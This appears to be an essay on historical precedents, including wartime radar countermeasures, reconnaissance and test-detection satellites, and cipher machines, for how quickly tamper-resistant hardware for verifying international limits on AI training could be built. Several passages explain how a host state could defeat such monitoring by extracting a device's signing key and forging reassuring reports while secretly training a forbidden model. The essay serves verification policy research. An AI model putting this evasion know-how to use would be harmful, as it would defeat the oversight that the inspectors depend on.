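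British scientists developed Window in 1942, and tests had shown by early 1943 that it would work. Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* explains that the government held it back because Germany might copy it and blind British radar. During those months German radar seemed to work as well as before, although the British could already defeat it. A host that found a flaw in a verification device would have a similar reason to wait and exploit it when it mattered most.

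The RAF first used Window against Hamburg on the night of July 24, 1943. Fisher, in *'Window'*, recalls being a wireless operator on one of the 791 bombers. British listeners monitoring German fighter frequencies could hear the controllers' and pilots' frustration, according to *R.V. Jones tells of pigeon who delivered detailed and copious intel* (2015), a blog post about a British intelligence scientist's memoir. Over the next ten days, Bomber Command flew 4,307 night sorties against Hamburg and other targets and lost 130 aircraft, or 3.0 percent. RAF studies suggested that losses of 5 percent, sustained for three months, would make a bomber force unacceptably ineffective.

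The fastest German response to Window was a tactic called Wild Boar, which needed no new radar. Fighter pilots waited over the target and attacked bombers they could see against the fires and searchlights. Major Hajo Herrmann had suggested it in April 1943 and had a unit by late June, so the Germans happened to have a substitute half ready when Window appeared. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes a German radar operator who helped defend Berlin that August: "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night." Bomber Command lost 7.6 percent of the aircraft it sent to Berlin on August 31 and 6.3 percent on September 3, less than six weeks after Window's debut.

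Part of that increase had other causes. Berlin is much farther from England than Hamburg, which gave the fighters more time, and the aging Stirling bombers had especially heavy losses on August 31. But the September raid consisted almost entirely of the better Lancasters, and its loss rate was still about twice that of the Hamburg period.

Technical countermeasures to Window took longer. German engineers reduced its effect on the Würzburg radar with two modifications, Würzlaus and Nuremberg. Würzlaus exploited the difference in speed between a bomber and foil drifting on the wind. The Germans also introduced a night-fighter radar, SN-2, whose longer wavelength made the existing strips the wrong size. The British then built a jammer, Piperack, against SN-2. The RAF kept dropping Window until the end of the war.

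### The H2S set from Rotterdam

On February 3, 1943, within days of H2S entering service, a Stirling bomber carrying an H2S radar set crashed near Rotterdam. German researchers were poorly placed to respond. Their centimeter-wave laboratories had closed the previous November under Hitler's order to abandon any project that could not be ready for the front within six months, and as late as January 15 the Air Ministry had called the closure irrevocable. The head of radar development at the electronics company Telefunken had also thought such short waves useless for radar.

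The crash reversed that decision. Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, follows the minutes of the committee that took over the work. The committee decided to copy the set and to build receivers that could detect its transmissions. Korfu was a ground receiver, and Naxos was a simpler receiver that eventually went into night fighters and submarines.

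| Date | Time since the crash | German progress |
|---|---|---|
| February 22, 1943 | 19 days | The committee holds its first meeting |
| June 22, 1943 | 4½ months | Engineers report test flights with a rebuilt H2S set |
| July 23, 1943 | 5½ months | Korfu has measured British radar signals during a raid on Berlin |
| September 11, 1943 | 7 months | The night-fighter version of Naxos makes its first experimental flight |
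| April 5, 1944 | 14 months | 30 night-fighter sets exist, but the forces don't have them yet |
| July 30, 1944 | 18 months | About 280 night-fighter sets are fitted or operating |

The Germans took under six months to detect H2S from the ground, seven to test a receiver in the air and about eighteen to equip night fighters in quantity. They began with damaged sets whose display units were beyond repair. Good detector crystals were scarce, and bombs destroyed the factory that made most of their magnetrons. Bauer blames the delays on bombing and a shortage of engineers, and thinks the Germans understood the technology well enough. A host attacking a verification device in peacetime would have undamaged samples and no air raids.

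But detecting H2S was also easier than defeating a sealed device would be, because H2S transmitted a signal that the enemy could pick up. A radar echo has to travel to the target and back, so its strength falls with the fourth power of the distance, while the outgoing pulse that reaches an enemy receiver weakens only with the square. Naxos could therefore be crude. It had an antenna that spun about 1,300 times a minute, a simple crystal detector and an amplifier adapted from obsolete equipment. It showed a bomber's direction but not its distance, yet by the end of 1943 it had a range of about 100 km. Extracting a signing key from a tamper-resistant enclosure is a very different job, so seven months is not an estimate of how long that would take.

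The British were developing an improved H2S with a wavelength of 3 cm. They wanted it mainly because the original set often failed to show large cities clearly, but the change of wavelength also gave German engineers another problem to solve. In April 1943, two months after the crash, the committee had predicted such a change. The British were preparing to issue the new set to their leading crews that autumn, and by the following April the Germans had two experimental receivers that covered both wavelengths. The new set had renewed the British advantage, probably for at least several months.

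### A laboratory for defeating radar

The United States also ran a crash program to develop countermeasures. *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* (Price, 1985) dates the first planning meeting to December 11, 1941, four days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Frederick Terman, an electrical engineer from Stanford, took charge of the new Radio Research Laboratory in February 1942 with $300,000 for its first six months. When he asked a senior colleague what countermeasures the country needed, the colleague replied that nobody knew, which was why they had hired him. After visiting England that spring, Terman set his staff to work on jammers for the two main German radars. American jammers first went into action during the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, about 17 months after Terman took charge.

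One of the laboratory's first targets was American radar. Every radar MIT had designed converted incoming signals to the same internal frequency, 30 MHz. Terman's engineers pointed an antenna at the nearby Radiation Laboratory and transmitted 10 kilowatts on that frequency. The radar designers responded by shielding that part of their receivers. Today this would be called a red team, and it worked quickly because the attackers and the designers were close by and on the same side.

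Spending on countermeasures grew large. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Radio Research Lab Developed Countermeasures* (1945) puts the program's cost at more than $24 million, while TIME's *Carpet & Window* puts the cost of American counter-radar at over $300 million, which presumably includes mass production. The Crimson also repeats an official estimate that the work saved more than 450 bombers in the Eighth Air Force alone. Price calls the government's press release of that month "mainly self-congratulatory", so the estimate deserves some caution. Still, the 17 months show that money can speed up an attacker's work as well as a designer's.

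### Why months of advantage were enough

Radar shows that crash development can succeed against a capable state. The argument against crash-program precedents therefore has to rest on the narrower claim that radar was worth having even though the enemy would eventually counter it.

American designers saved some time by leaving out protection against jamming. The Naval Research Laboratory's *Catalog of Antijamming Methods and Devices* (1946) states in its foreword, dated September 1945, that such protection "often was sacrificed" to other requirements and to get new radars into the field sooner. The committee that compiled the catalog thought this had been justified because enemy countermeasures did little harm to most American sets, but it did not expect to be so fortunate again. The speed of American radar development is therefore a poor guide to how fast the same engineers could have built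 radar that was hard to jam.

A temporary advantage was useful to a bomber force. Suppose an enemy needs seven months to defeat each version of a device and the owner replaces it every twelve. The owner then has the advantage for seven months of each year. With a verification device on the same schedule, the host would have five months a year to train a forbidden model while the inspector received reassuring reports, and the host would still have the finished model after the device was replaced.

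If two governments wanted to pause training for only a year, a device that resisted countermeasures for that year would be enough, and radar would be a fairly encouraging precedent. A host might also hesitate to use a countermeasure if it wasn't sure whether the inspector had discovered it.

The time a defeated device leaves its owner exposed is

exposure = time to notice the defeat + time to put a fix into service.

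The Germans noticed Window on the first night it was used. Other countermeasures took longer to recognize, even in wartime. On February 12, 1942, German warships sailed through the English Channel in daylight while ground stations jammed the British coastal radars. Many operators had never seen heavy jamming. They reported the clutter on their screens as equipment failure or local interference, according to Price, and their commanders didn't understand what was happening.

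Monica, a radar that warned British bomber crews of aircraft behind them, remained a liability for longer. The Germans captured a set after a week of use in early 1943 and built a receiver, Flensburg, that let night fighters home in on Monica's signals and entered service in early 1944. The British did not obtain a Flensburg set until July 13, when a German night fighter landed in England by mistake. Bauer quotes a British account of a long argument over whether bombers should keep transmitting. The argument ended on July 22, when the RAF's chief signals officer recommended that crews leave both Monica and H2S switched off until they were within 40 miles of enemy territory.

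Throughout those months the RAF could count the bombers that failed to return, but it could not tell from the count which device was helping the fighters find them. An inspector would not even have such a count, because forged reports give no sign of trouble, just as a cipher gives no sign that an enemy is reading it.

Once the British understood a problem, they could act on it without Germany's agreement. Surviving bombers returned to their own airfields, where mechanics could remove a radar set or fit a new one. For H2S and Monica, the first remedy was an order to switch them off.

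### Updates that both sides must approve

A treaty device could be updated too, and designers already plan for regular firmware changes. If the inspector could renew its advantage every few months, as the British did with the 3 cm radar, the device might not need to resist every attack for a decade.

Neither side could safely let the other update the firmware alone, because whoever controls the firmware controls what the device reports. An inspector could use an update to add spying functions, and a host could use one to falsify the reports. The obvious safeguard is a device that accepts new firmware only if both governments have signed it, but this would slow down every repair.

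Suppose the inspector discovers a serious flaw. To justify a fix, it would probably have to show the host's engineers what was wrong, and they would then know how to attack every device still running the old version. The host would want to examine the new code for hidden functions, which is a reasonable precaution and a convenient excuse for delay. If writing the fix took one month, the host's review three and installation two, the device would stay vulnerable for six months after the inspector found the flaw.

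The inspector would also have to confirm that the update had worked. If the host had already extracted the signing key, it could forge the device's report that it was running the new firmware. Someone would then have to visit the site, with the host's permission, to replace the keys or the hardware.

Governments could settle some of this in advance. The treaty could set a deadline for reviews and require the affected chips to stop working if the host missed it, which would give the host a reason not to delay. It could also allow extra inspections while a repair was pending. A host might refuse these terms because an inspector could invent a flaw to shut down a rival's data center or get more people inside it.

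Designers could also reduce the number of changes that need approval. The Naval Research Laboratory catalog recommends that operators be able to change a radar's frequency easily, ideally with a single control, because this would make most jamming much less effective. A verification device could contain several measurement methods that both sides had examined before installation, and the inspector could switch between them without notice. That would help only against attacks the designers had foreseen, and a stolen key would still need replacing. The added methods would also make the device more complex and slower to build, drawbacks the catalog lists for an easily tunable radar.

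## CORONA and Vela: satellites that stayed out of the observed state's hands

German engineers learned how H2S worked from a set that fell near Rotterdam. The Soviet Union was a capable rival with a lot to hide, but its engineers could never take apart CORONA, the first American satellite to photograph their country, because its camera stayed in orbit until it burned up in the atmosphere. Project Vela, which began a year after CORONA, put detectors for nuclear explosions into orbit. It is the closer precedent because its purpose was to verify a treaty.

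### Thirty months to the first film

In the mid-1950s the US Air Force was developing several reconnaissance satellites under one project. One design would scan its film in orbit and radio the pictures down, and another would drop the film to Earth in a capsule. According to NRO's *CORONA*, a history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, presidential advisers James Killian and Edwin Land came to doubt that the scanning design could deliver enough detail with existing technology. They also thought the whole project was moving too slowly. In December 1957 they and the officials in charge agreed to split off the film capsule as a separate "crash" effort, and President Eisenhower approved it on February 7, 1958.

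CORONA was built quickly partly because its planners settled for a less capable system. Analysts would have to wait for each capsule to come down, and the planners thought of the satellite as a stopgap until something better was ready.

Twelve missions then failed because of faults in the rocket, the satellite or the recovery system. The thirteenth worked, but it was a test vehicle with no film. The first completely successful mission launched on August 18, 1960, thirty months after Eisenhower's approval. Its capsule came back the next day with 3,000 feet of film covering 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, about a fifth of the country.

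Each failure gave engineers something specific to fix. The original acetate film broke in the vacuum of space, so the program switched to a polyester base. The small rockets that spun the capsule to steady it tended to explode, so engineers replaced them with jets of cold gas. Some faults hid others, because engineers couldn't test the capsule's descent until a rocket had reached orbit. Still, from the first launch in February 1959, they got a new result about every six weeks, compared with perhaps a year for each round of hostile testing on a sealed device.

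A failed CORONA flight was obvious because it returned no pictures of the Soviet Union. The twelve failures produced no false photographs, so they gave analysts no reason to distrust the photographs from later flights. But an inspector who discovered that a verification device had signed forged reports would have to doubt every earlier report as well.

The program could also change the design at any time without Moscow's approval. The first cameras could distinguish objects about 40 feet across, and the last could distinguish objects 5 to 7 feet across. CORONA, intended as a stopgap, flew 145 missions, the last on May 25, 1972.

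### How the Soviet Union could respond

Before CORONA, the United States photographed the Soviet Union from U-2 spy planes. The Soviet Union shot one down on May 1, 1960, which ended American flights over the country. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, note that the incident also ended hopes of a test-ban agreement at that month's Paris summit. CORONA flew far above the reach of the missile that hit the U-2. The Soviet Union later developed an anti-satellite weapon, which first destroyed a target in a test in 1968, but it never used the weapon against an American satellite, and the Americans would have known they had lost a satellite if it had.

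Hiding things was safer. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes on a path that anyone with a good radar can predict, so a crew could move a missile indoors before the camera passed over and bring it out afterwards. Soviet military doctrine used the word *maskirovka* for camouflage, decoys and deception in general.

These methods work well for small objects and short activities but poorly for a missile silo, which takes many months to dig and needs roads and fences around it. Analysts using CORONA's photographs found that the Soviet Union had far fewer strategic missiles than Americans had feared. The NRO also credits satellite photographs and intercepted signals with consistently accurate counts of Soviet missiles, bombers and submarines for the rest of the Cold War. The NRO is praising its own work, but the claim is plausible because the objects were big and stayed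 in place for years.

The Soviet Union could limit what CORONA photographed by hiding things on the ground, but it could not put false images on the film. If it had put a roof over a missile, the camera would still have taken a true photograph of the roof. An analyst would have known that the photograph didn't show what was underneath, and might well have asked why the roof was built. If the Soviet Union could have altered the film, the analyst would have seen an empty field and had no reason to ask anything. A host with an AI chip's signing key could do the equivalent of altering the film.

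### The SALT I rule on interference

The Soviet Union came to prefer being monitored from outside its borders to admitting inspectors. In late 1961, during the test-ban talks, it insisted that each country rely on its own equipment. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". CORONA had already revealed much of that weakness by late 1961.

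Diplomats called such equipment "national technical means" of verification. The term covers satellites and other sensors that a state operates itself, without needing access to the other side's territory. It entered treaty law through SALT I, the pair of arms agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on May 26, 1972, the day after the last CORONA launch. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. Each also promised not to impede verification through deliberate concealment, although neither had to change its existing construction practices.

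The promise not to interfere protects the satellites themselves. Breaches of the promise not to conceal, which protects what the satellites can observe, were harder to judge because people also cover things for ordinary reasons. In 1974 American officials saw that the Soviet Union was increasingly concealing its strategic weapons programs and raised the issue with Moscow. By early 1975 they judged that the concealment was no longer increasing. A possible case of interference was easier to settle. In 1975 American analysts traced strong infrared light that had reached their satellites from the Soviet Union to fires on natural gas pipelines.

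A treaty on AI chips could include the same promise not to interfere. But the satellite rule was enforceable because an attack on a satellite would probably leave a gap or a strange reading in its owner's data, whereas someone could steal a signing key without leaving either.

### Vela and the test ban

In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) cited Vela as a precedent when it recommended a DARPA program on AI verification. Vela grew out of talks in Geneva on banning nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, relying only on each other's word, and American officials worried that the Soviets might continue in secret. A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky concluded that satellites could detect explosions in space. According to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023), the nuclear weapons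 laboratories and ARPA, as DARPA was then called, both began the work in 1959 and soon merged their efforts.

The Vela program flew experimental detectors in 1961 and 1962 on Discoverer satellites, according to a U.S. Space Force history. Discoverer was the public cover name for CORONA. The Air Force ordered the Vela spacecraft in November 1961 and launched the first pair less than two years later, on October 16, 1963. The Limited Test Ban Treaty had entered into force six days before the launch.

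The Vela satellites orbited on opposite sides of the Earth at about 60,000 miles, with detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons. Each contained about 40,000 electronic components. Sandia Lab News reports no failures and credits repeated ground testing of every payload. Vela's testing, unlike CORONA's, was done before launch. Engineers checked for broken parts and radiation damage, and nobody was trying to fool the logic circuits.

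Vela was partly ready in time for the treaty, mostly because work on it started four years before the treaty existed. The treaty banned tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water, but the first satellites looked only into space. DARPA's *Vela*, a short official summary, describes the first pair as monitoring the atmosphere, but Sandia, which built the satellites' logic system, dates the first sensors that looked toward the Earth to the pair launched in April 1967, three and a half years after the treaty took effect and nearly eight after the program began. The treaty could take effect without those sensors because the United States had other ways to detect atmospheric tests, such as collecting radioactive debris.

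The planners also considered how a cheat might evade the satellites. Panofsky (2005), in *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe*, recalls a scheme for testing weapons in deep space, possibly behind the moon, with one rocket carrying the bomb and another carrying the instruments to measure it. His panel accepted that this could work but found it so expensive that the United States might be better off if the Soviets tried it, since the money would come out of other military programs. Every member endorsed this conclusion, including Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a test ban. The satellites launched in 1967 were able to detect explosions behind the moon.

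The panel asked whether cheating would be worth the cost, which is a much easier standard to meet than making cheating impossible. It could estimate that cost because the scheme needed large rockets. The cost of finding a flaw in a sealed chip is far harder to estimate, and a host that finds one may be able to use it on thousands of chips at very little extra cost.

### Hiding an explosion in a large cavity

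Underground tests were a more serious problem. An explosion deep in the ground gives off no electromagnetic signal, so detection depended on seismic waves. Brown and Bethe's *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground* suggested that burying a test might be the best way to conceal it. In August 1958, scientists from eight countries concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to 5 kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

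Within seven months, physicists at the RAND Corporation and the Livermore weapons laboratory proposed evading the network by setting off the bomb in the middle of a very large hole. An ordinary underground test crushes the surrounding rock. If the hole is big enough, the pressure at its wall is low enough for the rock to flex and spring back, which sends out a much weaker seismic wave.

In March 1959 an American government panel worked through the theory, which Berkner, in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, passed on to the White House. At long range a cavity might weaken the signal about 700 times. A network that could detect 5 kilotons would then miss anything up to

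5 kilotons × 700 = 3,500 kilotons.

The size of the cavity set a much lower limit in practice. At the pressure the panel assumed to be safe, each kiloton needed 150,000 cubic meters, so a 1-kiloton test required a cavity 66 meters across. Hiding 3,500 kilotons would have required one about a kilometer across. But the panel estimated that a state could wash out a cavity for about 7 kilotons in a salt dome in six months to a year, for $4 million to $7 million. It admitted that it knew little about cracks in the rock and called for immediate experiments.

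The experiments, known as Project Cowboy, began that December in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. Engineers set off charges of 20 to 2,000 pounds of conventional explosive in round chambers 12 and 30 feet across, and compared each with an equal charge packed tightly into the salt. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities* gives a predicted reduction of 132 times. Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, put the measured figure at about 120.

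The surprise was that an undersized hole still worked. Albert Latter, the RAND physicist whose theory this was, had expected that the muffling might vanish once the blast became too strong for the salt to spring back. A 1,000-pound charge in the small chamber exceeded that limit about fifteen times over, yet it still made a signal about 30 times weaker than a packed charge. Latter calculated that a violator could hide a 20-kiloton bomb in a cavity meant for only 1 or 2 kilotons, and cavities of that size already existed. Since even a badly undersized hole in salt weakened the signal by about 35 times compared with an ordinary Nevada test, the 20-kiloton bomb would have looked like one of at most

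20 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.6 kilotons,

well below what the network could reliably detect.

This was effectively a red team, and a good one. Many of its members wanted the test ban to fail, which gave them a motive to look for flaws in it, and supporters of the ban such as Hans Bethe checked their physics and agreed. Not all the objections held up. According to Burr and Montford, other American data from the same period wrongly suggested that the 1958 report had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes.

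The red team succeeded in about a year and a half partly because it only had to find a way around the observation, not break into a seismometer. Anyone could derive the weakness from published physics, measure it with ordinary explosives and estimate how large a hole each bomb needed. The answer also lasted, because better tools could not change how salt behaves. Tests of a sealed device don't give a lasting answer, because an opponent's tools can improve.

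The Americans then had Bethe present the scheme to the Soviets in Geneva, because he was known to favor a ban. Panofsky recalls that the Soviet delegation was stunned. It did not dispute the physics, but it asked whether the Americans had a political motive for raising it. A host might well ask the same of an inspector who reported a flaw in a verification device.

The United States and the Soviet Union knew about this weakness but did not agree on how to cover it. The United States wanted about 20 on-site inspections a year and later came down to 8 or 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet Union offered 2 or 3. The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal and banned tests only where monitoring from outside worked best. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Technology* (1989) still held that detecting muffled tests would take stations 100 to 1,000 kilometers apart, which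 meant putting stations inside the Soviet Union because the country was so large.

### What satellites can see of a data center

CORONA's schedule is a fair guide for only one part of AI verification, monitoring from outside, and it may even be pessimistic because the satellites already exist. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies use satellite images, infrared sensing and other sources to find large foreign data centers, partly in case governments want an agreement before other verification equipment is ready. Large data centers, like missile silos, have features that satellites can detect. They take a long time to build, need power lines and cooling equipment, and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A state could put one underground or split it among ordinary buildings, but an analyst could estimate the cost of doing so, much as Berkner's panel did for the hole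 in the salt.

A satellite is much less useful once the host has declared the building. Suppose a treaty allows the host to use a 500-megawatt data center to answer customers' questions but not to train a new model. The same chips can do both jobs, and the roof may be equally warm either way. Even a muffled explosion sends some signal through the ground, but a training run may produce no sign that a satellite could recognize. The inspector needs equipment much closer to the chips to tell the two jobs apart, in a building the host controls.

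## Cipher machines built against state codebreakers

CORONA was safe from Soviet engineers because they couldn't reach it. A cipher machine is much more exposed, since anyone with a radio receiver can collect the messages it produces. Both sides in the Second World War had skilled mathematicians working on such messages. The protection also has to last, because an enemy can record a message and decode it years later. A few months of advantage was enough for radar but would have been worth much less for a cipher machine.

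The United States built cipher machines that German and Japanese codebreakers apparently never broke, and it built one of them in thirty months. This is the best evidence against the argument that past crash programs overstate how fast adversary-resistant verification hardware can be built, because capable states were trying to break these machines and they stayed secure for years.

### SIGSALY, the secret telephone

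Early in the war, American and British leaders spoke across the Atlantic by radiotelephone. A scrambler, the A-3, divided their speech into five frequency bands, then shuffled and inverted them. Of the 3,600 possible arrangements, only six worked well enough to use. Boone and Peterson report in *The Start of the Digital Revolution* (2000) that a German station in the Netherlands was unscrambling the conversations in real time.

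Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, began work on a replacement in October 1940. *Telephone Security* (2008), a history in a journal of the National Security Agency (NSA), describes telephone secrecy at the time as a "cost be damned program". Ralph Potter, a Bell engineer, studied eighty patents for secret speech and found that all of the methods would surprise an eavesdropper, but a determined one could work them out.

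Bell's system, later named SIGSALY, turned speech into numbers. It used a vocoder, a device that measures a voice so that another machine can reconstruct it. Ten channels measured the strength of the voice at different frequencies and two measured its pitch. Fifty times a second, each channel produced a whole number from 0 to 5. SIGSALY added a random number from 0 to 5, the key, and sent the remainder after division by 6:

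transmitted number = (speech + key) mod 6.

If the speech number was 4 and the key was 5, SIGSALY transmitted 3. The receiving terminal had the same key, so it subtracted 5 to recover the 4. An eavesdropper who picked up the 3 learned nothing about the speech number, because each of the six possible speech numbers would give a 3 with exactly one value of the key, and all six key values were equally likely. More computing power would not have helped. Potter and his colleague Harry Nyquist had worked this out by May 1941, seven months into the project.

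The proof holds only if the key is random, stays secret and is never used twice. The engineers generated the key from electrical noise in large vacuum tubes and recorded it on phonograph records. Each record held twelve minutes of key, or 12 × 50 × 720 = 432,000 numbers. Couriers carried matching records to the two ends of the line, and the operators destroyed them after use. The turntables had to stay within a few milliseconds of each other for about an hour. No timing signal passed between them, so each terminal relied on its own crystal clock.

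Bell had a complete set of drawings ready for the manufacturer by April 1942, and the first terminals were working a year later. The system officially opened on July 15, 1943, with a conference between the Pentagon and London. The Army eventually had twelve terminals, each weighing about 55 tons. According to NSA's *SIGSALY* (2021), a terminal took 13 people to operate. The program cost about $28 million, or roughly $9,000 for each of the approximately 3,000 conferences it carried.

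Those figures help explain the speed. Almost nobody needed a terminal, so Bell could use existing teletype parts and fill a basement with them. A smaller version took longer. The Army ordered it in the fall of 1944 for delivery in March 1946, after the war had ended.

The evidence about attempts to break SIGSALY is thin. Alan Turing, one of Britain's leading codebreakers, reviewed it for the British government in early 1943. In *Bell Labs' Unsung Heros in the History of Computing*, a member of the Bell team recalls that Claude Shannon, who later founded information theory, tried and failed to break the code. Discovery UK's *What was SIGSALY and how did it help win WWII?* reports that the Germans recorded the transmissions but couldn't decode them. The proof is more convincing than any of these accounts, but it covers only calls that used the recorded key. SIGSALY had an alternative key source,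 built from relays and cipher machines, which *Telephone Security* describes as less secure.

### SIGABA

SIGABA, the main American cipher machine for important written messages, had no such proof, and its design took much longer. Like several machines of the period, it used rotors, which were wheels with 26 electrical contacts on each face and scrambled wiring between them. When an operator typed a letter, current passed through a row of rotors and came out as a different letter. Some of the rotors then turned, which changed the substitution for the next letter.

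An earlier American machine, invented by Edward Hebern, turned its rotors in a regular pattern. The Navy asked William Friedman, the Army's leading codebreaker, to test it, and he used the regularity to decipher every test message. Around 1926 he thought of using punched paper tape to make the rotors turn irregularly. In 1934 his assistant Frank Rowlett, who had the tedious job of making the tape, proposed using a second set of rotors to control the first. Mucklow (2015) recounts in *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine* that Friedman refused for months to hear the idea, until Rowlett threatened to quit.

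The two men had drafted the design by the end of summer 1935, but the Army had spent its research budget. They described the idea to the Navy, which built a series of prototypes from late 1936 to January 1941. The fighting in France in 1940 persuaded Navy officials to stop refining the machine and order it. The Army fielded its first 459 machines in June 1941, about seven years after Rowlett's proposal.

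Production was much faster. Factories were delivering more than 300 machines a month by 1943, and the services had 10,060 at the end of the war. SIGABA is therefore a better example of rapid manufacturing than of rapid design.

SIGABA's record is excellent. German codebreakers began studying messages that were almost certainly from SIGABA in March 1944 and gave up that September because the work seemed unproductive. After the war, captured German specialists talked freely about the Allied ciphers they had read but had nothing to report about SIGABA. Even so, according to NSA's *Changing Machines*, some American cryptologists worried that continued use might make it vulnerable.

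### The STU-III

The third case is the STU-III, a Cold War secure telephone about twice the size of an ordinary one. NSA had been trying to put such a phone on officials' desks for years. It had built only about 10,000 of the previous model, the STU-II, according to the Crypto Museum, and each cost $12,000 to $25,000.

NSA began studying a cheaper phone in 1983 and used competition to save time. In spring 1984 it asked five companies to propose designs. Burnham (1985), in *U.S. Selects Three to Produce and Service New Secure Telephones*, reports that each received $1 million. In March 1985 NSA chose AT&T, RCA and Motorola to develop phones in parallel, and it hired GTE to build the system that would supply the phones' keys. NSA provided the cryptography, and the three phone companies provided the engineering and factories. These companies could sell phones directly to approved buyers, which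 gave them a reason to keep the price down. NSA's internal magazine, *Cryptolog* (1985), describes this parallel approach as necessary for delivery in early 1987.

The project stayed roughly on schedule. In July 1986 the three companies received production contracts worth $190 million for almost 50,000 phones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The NSA awarded contracts for secure phones* (1986). Motorola's version came out in 1987, about four years after the first study, and buyers had ordered about 80,000 STU-IIIs by July 1988. The government phased the phones out between 2005 and 2009.

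NSA also saved time by running the project with a limited management plan and without review by the Pentagon's acquisition board. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *DoD-Wide Audit of the Secure Terminal Unit-III Program* (1990) criticizes this. Pentagon departments had asked for about 975,000 phones, which would have cost about $1.95 billion, but nobody had budgeted for that many. The large commercial market NSA had hoped for had not appeared either. People running a crash program accept this sort of waste, which had little to do with whether an enemy could break the phone.

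As with the vaccines, much of the science was old. *History of Secure Voice Coding* traces the phone's method of compressing speech to a 1974 demonstration.

### Why these machines could be built quickly

All three designs followed a principle that the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. A cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret, and the key should be easy to change. Designers who follow this principle don't have to guess how long a mechanism will stay hidden, and if they lose a machine they can recover by issuing new keys.

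The Army and Navy relied on this in the last months of the war in Europe. They suspected, wrongly, that the enemy had got hold of a SIGABA, so they made new rotors for every machine.

The part of SIGSALY that had to resist codebreakers was also small, which helped. A terminal contained 384 vacuum tubes of one type alone, and technicians spent sixteen hours a day maintaining it, but most of the equipment processed speech, kept time or drove the radio. When the turntables drifted apart, the conversation usually stopped at once, which made the fault obvious. The secrecy came from one addition and a supply of random numbers. This made it possible to use Anderson's solution for the outnumbered tester, which is to keep the critical part small enough to check completely.

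SIGABA's designers were also experienced attackers. In 1932 William Friedman and three younger colleagues made up most of the Army's codebreaking organization. This was a tiny red team, but its members had spent years breaking ciphers and knew which weaknesses to look for. They had done much of this work before the rush to produce SIGABA began. A government without such a group could hire mathematicians quickly but would have to wait for them to gain that experience.

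Finally, the people who held the machines wanted them to work. A special Army company of 81 officers and 275 enlisted soldiers ran the SIGSALY terminals. At British bases, American crews operated SIGABA in rooms that British personnel could not enter. Operators sometimes made mistakes, and the Germans read messages from a simpler American machine, the Hagelin, when soldiers neglected to change its daily key. But it is much easier to design a machine that withstands careless users than one that withstands hostile users with a laboratory.

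### Enigma and Lorenz

German cipher machines had most of the same advantages. Enigma, the standard machine of the German armed forces, used changeable keys. Its operators were loyal, and Germany had capable codebreakers who could have tested it.

Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring of the military Enigma in late 1932 and were soon reading its messages. They shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939, and the British read large amounts of Enigma traffic during the war. With its plugboard, Enigma had more than 10²⁰ possible daily settings, too many to try one by one, but structural flaws in the machine let the codebreakers rule out most of them.

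One flaw was that Enigma never turned a letter into itself. Codebreakers who guessed that a message contained a certain phrase could slide the phrase along the coded text and reject every position where a letter matched. A wrong position for a phrase of *n* letters passes this test with a probability of about (25/26)ⁿ. For 20 letters that is 46 percent, so the test removed over half of the wrong positions before anyone used a machine. Electromechanical machines called bombes then searched for settings consistent with the remaining positions.

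Lorenz, which the German high command used for teleprinter messages, failed in a different way. It added a key to each message much as SIGSALY did, except that the arithmetic was mod 2. The key came from twelve rotating wheels instead of random noise, so it had a pattern, and an operator could produce the same key twice by mistake. One did so in August 1941, when he sent a message of about 4,000 characters and then sent it again with small changes on the same settings. Subtracting one transmission from the other removes the key:

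(message 1 + key) − (message 2 + key) = message 1 − message 2.

John Tiltman, a British codebreaker, untangled the two messages and recovered a long stretch of key. By early 1942 his colleague Bill Tutte had used it to deduce the machine's structure. The British didn't see a Lorenz machine until the end of the war.

Both machines kept delivering readable messages to their German users, and nothing in a message could reveal that someone else had read it. The German navy investigated suspicious submarine losses, but it could blame them on spies, radar or radio direction-finding. The British kept these explanations plausible, for example by sending a reconnaissance aircraft to "discover" a ship whose position they already knew.

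Even in captivity, the German cipher expert Erich Hüttenhain told his interrogators that Enigma was unbreakable if operators followed the instructions. He added that a vast installation of punched-card machines might break it, but he thought this only slightly possible. So he saw roughly how an enemy might succeed but underestimated what the enemy would spend. Japan was also overconfident. A Japanese assessment, quoted in an NSA copy of a lecture by William Friedman, includes the admission "We felt foolishly secure".

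The British began reading messages encrypted with Germany's Lorenz machine in 1942. Germany had still not noticed when it surrendered, so a faster process for fixing the machine would not have helped.

### The problem with counting the survivors

A fair test of whether a determined government can build a secure device quickly has to include the machines that failed. SIGSALY and SIGABA alone would be a biased sample, because people remember them for resisting codebreakers.

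| System | Owner | What the opponent achieved |
|---|---|---|
| A-3 scrambler | United States and Britain | Germans listened in real time |
| Convoy code | Allies | Germans read it |
| Strip cipher | United States | Germans read most of it |
| Hagelin | United States | Germans read it after operator errors |
| Purple | Japan | Americans read it |
| Enigma | Germany | Poles, British and Americans read much of it |
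| Lorenz | Germany | British read much of it |
| Typex | Britain | No known success |
| SIGABA | United States | No known success |
| SIGSALY | United States | No known success |

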